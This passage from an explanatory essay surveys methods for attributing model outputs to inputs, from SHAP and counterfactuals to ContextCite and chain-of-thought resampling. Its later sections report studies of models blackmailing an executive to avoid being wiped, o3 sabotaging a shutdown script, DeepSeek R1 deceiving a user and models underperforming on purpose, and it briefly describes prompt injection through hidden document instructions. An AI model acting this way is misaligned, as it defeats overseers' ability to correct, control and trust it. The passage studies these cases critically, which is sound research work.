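If each variable appears only once in a formula, as in N's "(a and b) or c", their algorithm finds every input's responsibility in two passes. On the night (1, 1, 1), the first pass works upwards and finds that reversing "a and b" takes one change, as does reversing c. The second pass works downwards. Both sides of the "or" are true, so neither is decisive until we reverse the other. That takes one change, so the rain, the blockage and the alarm each have a responsibility of 1/2, as before. For other formulas, the researchers had to work through the whole truth table.

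They generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables, ten for each number of variables, and trained a relu network to reproduce each formula perfectly. Each network had 12 inputs, so at least two were irrelevant to the formula. For every possible input, they compared the attribution with the true responsibilities, using a divergence measure that is 0 when the two match. The table gives the results for formulas with ten variables.

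| Method | Only "and" and "or" | Also "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Gradient times input | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX, the researchers' own method, divides the inputs into blocks, finds the smallest number of other blocks it must mask to make each block decisive, and then repeats the search inside the blocks that matter. Because B-ReX is designed to estimate responsibility, scoring best on a test of responsibility shows that it works as intended, not that the other methods mismeasure the quantities they are designed to measure.

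On the night (1, 1, 1), for example, the responsibilities are equal, but the exact Shapley values with a zero baseline are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). These exact values would still have a divergence of about 0.06 (using natural logarithms). Responsibility also has no sign, so a method gets no credit in the test for showing whether an input raised or lowered the output.

In another test, a method succeeded only if its highest-scoring inputs were exactly those that Tritscher and colleagues define as relevant. On a formula that joins two "exclusive or" pairs with "and", B-ReX succeeded in only 64 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the gradient and 73 per cent for DeepLIFT.

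The same test exposed a failure in estimating attributions, not in defining them. On a formula built from "and", the program for Shapley values succeeded in 88 per cent of cases and Kernel SHAP in only 7 per cent. Both programs estimate Shapley values, so a gap this large suggests that at least one did so poorly. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues ran both with their default settings, as many users would.

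The study checks attributions against a known answer, but its formulas are tiny and their variables are independent. The networks also need to match the formulas only when the inputs are zeros and ones. Gradient-based methods depend on how the networks behave between those values, where the formulas are undefined.

### Models that agree on the label

Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the method the same and varied the model. The study used 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. On each dataset, it trained logistic regression, which is a linear model, and four models that each combine many decision trees. It repeated the training with three random seeds.

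Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases that all five models labelled identically, about 68 per cent on average. He then compared the SHAP rankings for every pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of them. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based and a linear one.

The two models' top three features, the ones people are most likely to read about, differed in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. For defendants whom both models labelled as high-risk, one tree-based model gave most weight to prior convictions and the linear model to age. On census data about income, the linear model's top features included the person's sex, while the tree-based model's were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor could therefore suspect the linear model of sex discrimination but not the tree-based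 one, even for people whom both had labelled identically.

Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model, or hypothesis class, causes the disagreement. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's value, while in a tree-based model it can also depend on other features. He added neural networks in a smaller comparison.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
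|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The type of model explains little of the disagreement for neural networks, since two networks agreed only slightly more with each other than with models of other types. Thackshanaramana suggests that training leads networks to different solutions depending on their random starting points, but acknowledges that his theory doesn't cover this.

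The evidence for the other models also has weaknesses. In what he calls the central experiment, two copies of the tree-based model XGBoost trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings use all the data at every step, so the seed has almost no effect. The two copies were probably the same model, and if so, their agreement is not evidence about variation in training.

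The main study also used one program to compute SHAP values for trees and another for the linear model, so some of the gap could come from the software. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to both types of model on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. He attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, which would make any two models look more alike. The linear approximations and the difference in software may each explain part of the change.

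A more basic problem is that two models can give the same labels while computing different functions. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income, a, and credit history, b, each of which is 1 if good and 0 if not. The first lender's score is 0.6a + 0.3b, the second's is 0.3a + 0.6b, and both approve anyone who scores more than 0.7. They make the same decisions, because both approve only applicants with good income and good history. Yet for these applicants, the Shapley values of the score with a zero baseline are (0.6, 0.3) for the first lender and (0.3, 0.6) for the second.

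Both models are linear, so rankings can reverse even between models of the same type. If we explain the decision instead of the points, treating approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) for both lenders. Attributions that disagree in this way are both correct, because they describe different functions.

Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations across several models to see whether an explanation is stable. When the average was above 0.7, a further model agreed with the explanation 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when it was below 0.5. He chose these thresholds using the same data, so they may work less well elsewhere. Stability across models is relevant to someone studying reoffending or disease, but much less so to a defendant, who needs to know how the court's own model reached its result.

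### Which disagreements are errors?

On (1, 1, 0), occlusion gives the rain a score of 1 and the Shapley value gives it 1/2. Both scores are correct because they measure different quantities, as do scores computed from different baselines or for different outputs.

Two programs meant to compute the same Shapley values, with the same network, baseline and output, should agree. If they don't, at least one is inaccurate, and taking more samples should reduce the difference. Integrated gradients computed with too few steps can also disagree, and using more steps should reduce that difference.

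A reader can also draw a false conclusion from a correctly calculated score, for example by inferring from the score of 1 for G that more rain would raise the estimate. Running G with more rain can reveal this mistake, but comparing methods can't, because every complete method gives the same score when a network has only one feature.

### Is a single counterfactual an explanation?

A correct answer about one changed input doesn't reveal how important each feature is, how the output varies with it or how features interact. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) describes a man with an income of $32,000 whose bank refuses him a loan. The bank's model would have approved him at $35,000. From this alone, he can't tell whether his chances rise steadily with income or jump at exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he enrolled on an MBA course.

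White and d'Avila Garcez draw on James Woodward's theory of explanation, which requires both a general equation relating causes to effects and particular counterfactuals that follow from it. The equation must correctly describe what would happen if someone intervened on the cause, so a true generalisation isn't enough. The rule that men who take birth control pills don't become pregnant lets us deduce that a man who takes them won't, but the pills don't explain why.

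White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the network's outputs near the input and checks it against counterfactuals found by running the network. In one example, a network estimated a 26 per cent probability that a person earned more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised this to 57 per cent, while CLEAR's equation predicted 61 per cent. CLEAR reports the error of 4 percentage points, so a user can see how far to trust the equation. LIME also produces an equation. Kernel SHAP fits a regression too, but White and d'Avila Garcez point out that its coefficients are Shapley values, which don't directly give the effect of changing a feature's value.

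An accurate equation may be too complicated for most people to understand. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that different users need different levels of detail, so a data scientist might study the full equation while a customer sees only the most important features. This is sensible, but it weakens their demand, because the customer still doesn't get the equation. A neural network is itself an exact equation, so the difficulty is finding one that is both short enough to read and accurate over the range that matters.

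An applicant can still challenge a decision with a single counterfactual and no equation. If changing only her sex would reverse a refusal, the model used her sex in this case. Under Woodward's theory, one such change is enough to show that a feature is a direct cause.

A feature's absence from a list of counterfactuals proves much less. Software usually looks for the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. Suppose either a $3,000 rise in income or a different postcode would reverse a refusal, and the software treats the new postcode as the larger change. The applicant may then hear only about income, although her postcode is also a cause. A lender could even choose a measure of distance that keeps the postcode off the list. To show that a feature played no part, an investigator would have to try all its values, alone and together with changes to other features.

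### Which causal claims can experiments support?

The same gap between evidence and claims exists in research on a network's internal units. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which quantity they want to know and which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence, a set they call an equivalence class. The networks F, G and K form an equivalence class for a user who sees only the rain's score. That user can identify the rise from the baseline, which is the same in all three, but not how the network would respond to more rain.

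Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. They compared the wording of each claim with the kind of evidence behind it, and roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A typical paper showed that changing some units altered the output on average, and then called them "the" circuit for that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues describe these gaps as potential ones because the study is a pilot and inferred the strength of claims from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only out of habit.

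In N, activating the hidden unit h is enough to produce a flood forecast, but h is not the only route, because the alarm can produce one without it. An experiment that only activates h would miss the alarm's route. Joshi and colleagues recommend also testing whether the behaviour disappears when researchers disable the units, and note that ruling out other routes takes still more evidence.

Pietro Barbiero and colleagues (2026) hold that an explanation should keep its meaning when we redescribe a network's internal numbers without changing its behaviour. Joshi and colleagues regard this view as compatible with their own approach, but object that Barbiero and colleagues haven't yet shown which practical failures follow when an explanation breaks this rule. They also worry that favouring descriptions people find natural could hide structures that people have no words for.

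Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) judge methods more pragmatically, by their success on test tasks chosen to represent a practical goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite detectors built on a network's internal features that worked on familiar data but failed when the data changed.

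How much this reply matters depends on whether the user can check the result. An engineer who treats an attribution as a hint and then runs the network on the altered input doesn't need a guarantee that the attribution is right. A hospital that wants to know how its model will behave with next year's patients can't run that test yet, so it needs a reason to expect its findings from this year's patients to hold.

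## Which parts of a prompt drove a language model's answer?

An engineer can check an attribution by running the network on a changed input, but with text it is harder to choose that input. For N's rain input, 0 means a dry night. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers learned in training, and a list of zeros doesn't correspond to any word. Meaning also depends on the neighbouring words, so deleting a word can change the meaning of the words that remain. If "not" is deleted from "the drain is not blocked", the sentence means that the drain is blocked. The output is also a probability distribution over answers that may run to thousands of words, so it can change in many ways.

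### Four ways to remove a sentence

Suppose someone writes, "Heavy rain is forecast. The drain was cleared on Monday. Should I move my boxes out of the cellar?" The model answers that the boxes can stay. To find out whether the sentence about the drain made a difference, we have to decide what the prompt would have contained instead.

| Replacement | New text | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
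| Delete | Nothing | What if the householder had not mentioned the drain? |
| Mask | "[removed]" | What if she had visibly withheld something? |
| Rewrite by hand | "The drain is still blocked." | What if she had reported this particular alternative? |
| Resample | Sentences that a model generates at this point | What if she had written something else that the model finds likely? |

After a deletion, the answer depends on the model's default expectation about drains. If that default is a clear drain, deleting the sentence that says the drain is clear has no effect, even though reporting a blockage might reverse the answer. A mask leaves a visible gap, so the measured effect includes the model's response to the gap itself. Rewriting gives the most precise contrast, but it tests only the alternative that the investigator thought of. Resampling averages over many alternatives, as a background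 distribution does, but the model generates them. If nearly all of them describe a clear drain, the resampled prompts hardly differ from the original.

The householder wants to know whether the state of the drain matters, so the rewritten sentence is the most useful comparison for her. Deleting documents works well for someone who wants to know which of fifty retrieved documents a model used, because each one could realistically have been missing from the search results.

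### Three ways to measure the change

The measure that takes the least computation is the probability of the original answer under the changed prompt. The investigator runs the model once on the changed prompt followed by the original answer and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, with no random sampling. However, this measure depends on the answer's exact wording. Suppose the original answer is "No, leave them", with a probability of 0.4, and the model gives "No, they're fine" the same probability. After part of the prompt is deleted, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. The original answer has lost three-quarters of its probability, but the advice is the same.

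Another option is to sample many answers and count how often a behaviour occurs, such as advising the householder to leave the boxes. This ignores differences in how the answers are worded, but someone has to define the behaviour, and the count is noisy. With 100 samples, a rate near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

If no single behaviour is of interest, a person or a second model can judge whether the answer's meaning changed. Software often does this by turning each answer into a vector and comparing the directions of the two vectors. This is convenient for long answers, but two sentences that differ only by a "not" can have similar vectors and opposite meanings.

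A change in a rate also doesn't show whether the sentence changed the answer in one conversation. Joshi and colleagues warn about this gap between averages and single cases. Suppose that in 60 per cent of samples with the sentence, and 40 per cent without it, the model says the boxes can stay. Anywhere from a third to all of those answers given with the sentence might have been different without it. An investigator could reuse the same random numbers in both runs, but the result would then depend on how the software turns random numbers into words.

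### ContextCite

Companies often supply a language model with documents to answer from. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of those documents led a model to make a particular statement. They distinguished this from asking which parts support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, nothing in the documents supports the claim, but the misread sentence caused it.

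Their method works as follows:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of the sources, with every subset equally likely, and compute the probability p of the original statement. Repeat this for a few dozen subsets.
3. Convert each p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sources were present, with a penalty that sets small weights to 0.
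5. Use the weights as the scores.

This is close to a version of LIME that weights all runs equally and deletes sources instead of replacing them. The penalty lets the method work with few runs because a typical statement depends on only a handful of sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence article in which two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

Suppose two sentences both report that the drain is blocked, and the model gives a flood a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Leave-one-out scores both sentences 0, as it usually does for redundant causes. On the converted scale, 0.9 is about 2.2 and 0.1 is about −2.2. Deleting one sentence changes nothing if the other is present and lowers the value by 4.4 if it isn't. Without the penalty, the linear model gives each sentence the average of these two effects, 2.2. It identifies both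 causes, but it predicts that deleting one would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, when the probability would stay at 0.9.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the probability of the statement fell when they deleted the highest-scoring sources, and checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Both tests delete text, as ContextCite does, so they don't show how well the scores would predict the effect of rewriting a sentence.

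In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. Models answered questions more accurately with only the highest-scoring sources than with all the material.

ContextCite can miss a cause when it attributes a single sentence of a long answer, because it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed. If the answer begins "The drain is blocked" and continues "so move your boxes", deleting the report of the blockage from the prompt may hardly affect the advice, because the model's input still includes the answer's first sentence. The score then measures the report's direct influence on the advice but omits its influence through the earlier sentence.

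### Later work on attributing answers to documents

Leave-one-out needs one run for every source, which takes a lot of compute for long documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates it with less compute, for example by using a proxy model to decide which sources are worth testing. This loses some accuracy, and users can adjust how much by changing the size of the proxy and the share of sources it retains. ContextCite's scores can differ from leave-one-out scores even with unlimited runs, as the example of the two redundant sentences shows, although *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as another approximation to leave-one-out.

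Other researchers train models to provide the attributions themselves. SelfCite, cited in *C²-Cite* (2026), uses self-supervised training for context attribution, so it does not need people to label the right citations.

*CiteEval* (2025) leaves the prompt intact and uses a judge model to label each sentence of an answer as coming from the question, the retrieved documents, earlier sentences of the answer or the answering model's own knowledge. The judge may use the last label only if the information can't be found in, or reasonably inferred from, the other three sources. It would therefore attribute "Paris is the capital of France" to the documents if one of them mentioned it, even though the answering model would probably have written the same sentence without that document. The labels help check whether the documents support an answer, but they don't show whether the answer would have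 been different without them.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the text from which the model continues, so we can ask of each one, as of a sentence in the prompt, whether it made a difference. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, defined the counterfactual importance of a sentence S as

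importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers over 100 continuations that include S. For p(A′), the model continues 100 times from just before S, writing a new sentence T in its place, and the calculation keeps only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are:

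D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

If the right answer has probability 0.9 with sentence S and 0.5 without it, and there is only one wrong answer, the importance of S is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Importance is never negative, so a sentence that makes the right answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 wrote for 10 hard mathematics problems. In one problem, the model had to find how many digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has in binary. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, overlooking that the first 6 becomes 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In the thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and from there it usually reached the right answer, 19.

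An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. That method missed the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion and could not give the right answer. Across the dataset, forced answering rated calculations as most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. The results differ because the methods use different counterfactuals. Forced answering shows what the model could answer if its reasoning stopped there, and resampling shows where the reasoning would have led.

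Two measures based on the model's attention correlated only weakly with resampling (rank correlations of about 0.2). Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, since the measures capture partly different kinds of influence and resampling is noisy. They acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle overdetermination, which is likely in reasoning because a model that skips a step can take it later.

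### When the model repeats what was removed

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this repetition by resampling again whenever the removed idea came back. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts needed. They measured importance using only the continuations in which the idea never returned.

They tried this on a fictional scenario that Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had published. In it, a model has access to a firm's emails, which show that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. Their reasoning may include sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that survival takes precedence over ethics, but these sentences don't by themselves show that self-preservation was the motive.

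In four reasoning models, such sentences disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind of sentence. Removing them barely changed the distribution of outcomes, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. This is partly to be expected, because a plan to threaten the executive comes close to stating the outcome, and reasoning without such a plan will rarely end in a threat.

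Macar and colleagues call their result on self-preservation a null finding and don't claim that it settles the models' motives. The result concerns sentences in the reasoning, not the emails that announce the shutdown. Those emails could be a cause of the blackmail even if every later remark about survival had no effect on it. To test that, an investigator would have to change the emails.

### Hand edits and resampled sentences

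Earlier studies often tested a chain of thought by inserting sentences the researchers wrote. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model itself generated at the same point and that expressed the same kind of thought, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried sentences from other models and from the same model in a different context.

The resampled sentences had much larger effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, in some cases reducing them to zero, while the effects of the other insertions were mostly near zero. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4 per cent of resampled ones. But nearly the same share of each led the model to change its plan, 64.7 and 67.4 per cent. The handwritten sentences therefore often changed the model's plan briefly without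 changing its final decision.

Macar and colleagues conclude that using sentences the model would not have written can understate the influence of reasoning, because the model ignores or corrects them. The evidence supports this for these scenarios, but the resampled sentences must have differed in wording or content, since the same words in the same place give a language model the same output distribution whoever wrote them. The resampled sentences may have fitted the context better, as Macar and colleagues think, or been more specific, for example by naming another person to contact. Someone who wants to know whether a particular warning in a prompt would prevent blackmail should still test that warning, even if the model would be very unlikely to write it.

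Resampling also showed how a hint in the prompt can influence the answer through the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favoured one of the wrong answers. They chose 40 questions on which the remark made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they found a chain of thought that gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then added the first few sentences of each chain to a prompt without the remark and let the model continue.

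The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence contained the error. The hint had changed many small choices in the reasoning, including how often the model stopped to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often with the hint. Deleting the hint but leaving the finished reasoning in place would therefore underestimate the hint's effect, as happens when ContextCite holds the earlier part of an answer fixed.

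### Do the reasons a model cites change its answer?

People can also ask a chatbot to explain its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons in models' explanations with the parts of the question that affected their answers. It used concepts, such as the ages of two job candidates, rather than single words, because explanations refer to concepts.

A concept's causal effect is the divergence between the model's answers to the original question and to a version with the concept changed, averaged over the changed versions. Its implied effect is the share of explanations, for the original and changed questions, that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two effects across concepts.

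In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the candidates' genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. The swap has a causal effect of about 0.42, but none of the model's explanations mentioned gender.

Another question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent. The table gives the causal effect of each concept and, in brackets, the share of explanations that cited it.

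| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 (100%) | 0.03 (100%) | 0.03 (55%) |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 (2%) | 0.03 (0%) | 0.03 (0%) |
| Their wealth | 0.28 (2%) | 0.64 (0%) | 0.03 (10%) |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-3.5 has the highest faithfulness here, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, its second-largest influence. A correlation can be high even when the explanations omit what an auditor is looking for. Claude's three effects are equal to two decimal places, so there were almost no differences for its explanations to reflect. Its score of 0.45 probably comes largely from the statistical model, which shares information between questions, and the interval around it runs from −0.18 to 1.

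The results also depended on how the information was changed. All three models almost always declined to choose between the men. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, so mentioning wealth had made them more likely to decline, an effect of safety training. When they instead swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now the rich one, which revealed a bias. The models' explanations mentioned neither this bias nor the effect of safety training.

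On medical exam questions, the faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one case, removing the patient's mental state from the question had the largest effect, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose removal had small effects. The cited facts may still have mattered, because several symptoms that point to one diagnosis can be redundant causes. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

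The study used 30 questions from each dataset and had GPT-4o write the altered versions, which sometimes contained errors. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that several models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were working on math problems when they received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown script, sometimes even when the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

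Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered another explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The prompt told the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without stating which mattered more. They varied the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
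| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

They also ran the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and found no resistance.

The figures aren't comparable with Palisade's, which measure successful sabotage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including a harmless look around the file system or an attempt to submit answers early. Much of the 93 per cent in the first row was therefore not sabotage.

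Palisade compared prompts with and without an instruction to allow the shutdown. Some resistance remained when the prompt included the instruction, so the lack of an instruction was not the whole cause. In a follow-up, Palisade varied the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt, and some resistance still remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their set-up and confirmed that these worked less well than their own prompts.

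The contrast between the second and third rows supports their explanation, because the remaining resistance disappeared when the prompt stated the priority. But the same edit also added an instruction to keep requesting problems, since Gemini had sometimes treated stopping all action as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may come from that clarification.

The threat to wipe the model is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda added it only to the prompt that already gave shutdown priority, where the model always complied. In N, rain makes no difference while the alarm is sounding, and a threat could likewise make no difference while a clear instruction determines the answer. The result does show that any drive for survival was too weak to override the instruction. To detect such a weak drive, an investigator would have to add the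 threat to the second prompt, where the model complied 84 per cent of the time, and see whether that rate fell.

Critics in the comments on the post raised a different objection, that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already doing what worries them, because shutdown would interfere with almost any task. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning but doesn't remove it. Someone replied that this motive is narrow and depends on the task at hand, unlike a general tendency to survive, and that the experiments provide no additional evidence of such a tendency. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call the behaviour self-preservation, and less about what caused it.

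The evidence from these prompts indicates that the conflict between instructions was a cause of the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but they consider the set-up too sensitive to wording to measure one. Gemini's reasoning also suggested that it often treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. When Gemini failed to comply, this suspicion appeared in its reasoning in 33 per cent of cases without the advance instruction and 89 per cent with it.

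### Newer investigations

Researchers have since tried to avoid such ambiguities from the start. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, published in March 2026, draws on more than 20 test environments and warns that conflicting instructions and nudges can produce behaviour that looks interesting but reflects only the set-up.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt were by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's behaviour, though it can be hard to determine what an edit changed. In one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived a user, apparently to remain consistent with earlier behaviour that the investigators had written into the conversation. In a separate test, where models deliberately did badly at mathematics, changing the prompt gave evidence against self-preservation as R1's motive. In a discussion, the investigators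 said the results had replicated on o3, but they were less confident about that model because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

Finding an informative edit still takes time, and Anthropic has automated part of the search with a pipeline called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model reads them as it searches for edits that change a behaviour. Anthropic then tested whether other models could judge from a transcript whether an edit had its claimed effect. Judges that also had tools for reading the original model's internal activity did no better than a judge that saw only the transcript. Training models on CHIVE's examples made them substantially better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including in settings the training had not covered.
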